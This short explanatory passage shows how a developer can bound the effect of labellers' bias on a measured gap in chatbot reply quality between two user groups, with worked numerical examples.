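A developer who can't measure the labellers' bias exactly may still be able to estimate its maximum size. Suppose earlier experiments suggest that labellers favour or penalise group B by no more than 0.3 points. If the measured gap is 0.5 points, the true gap is between 0.2 and 0.8, leaving random error aside, so the labels show that the chatbot serves B worse, but not exactly how much worse. If the measured gap is 0.1, the true gap could be anything from 0.4 points against B to 0.2 points against A, so the labels don't show which group gets the worse replies.
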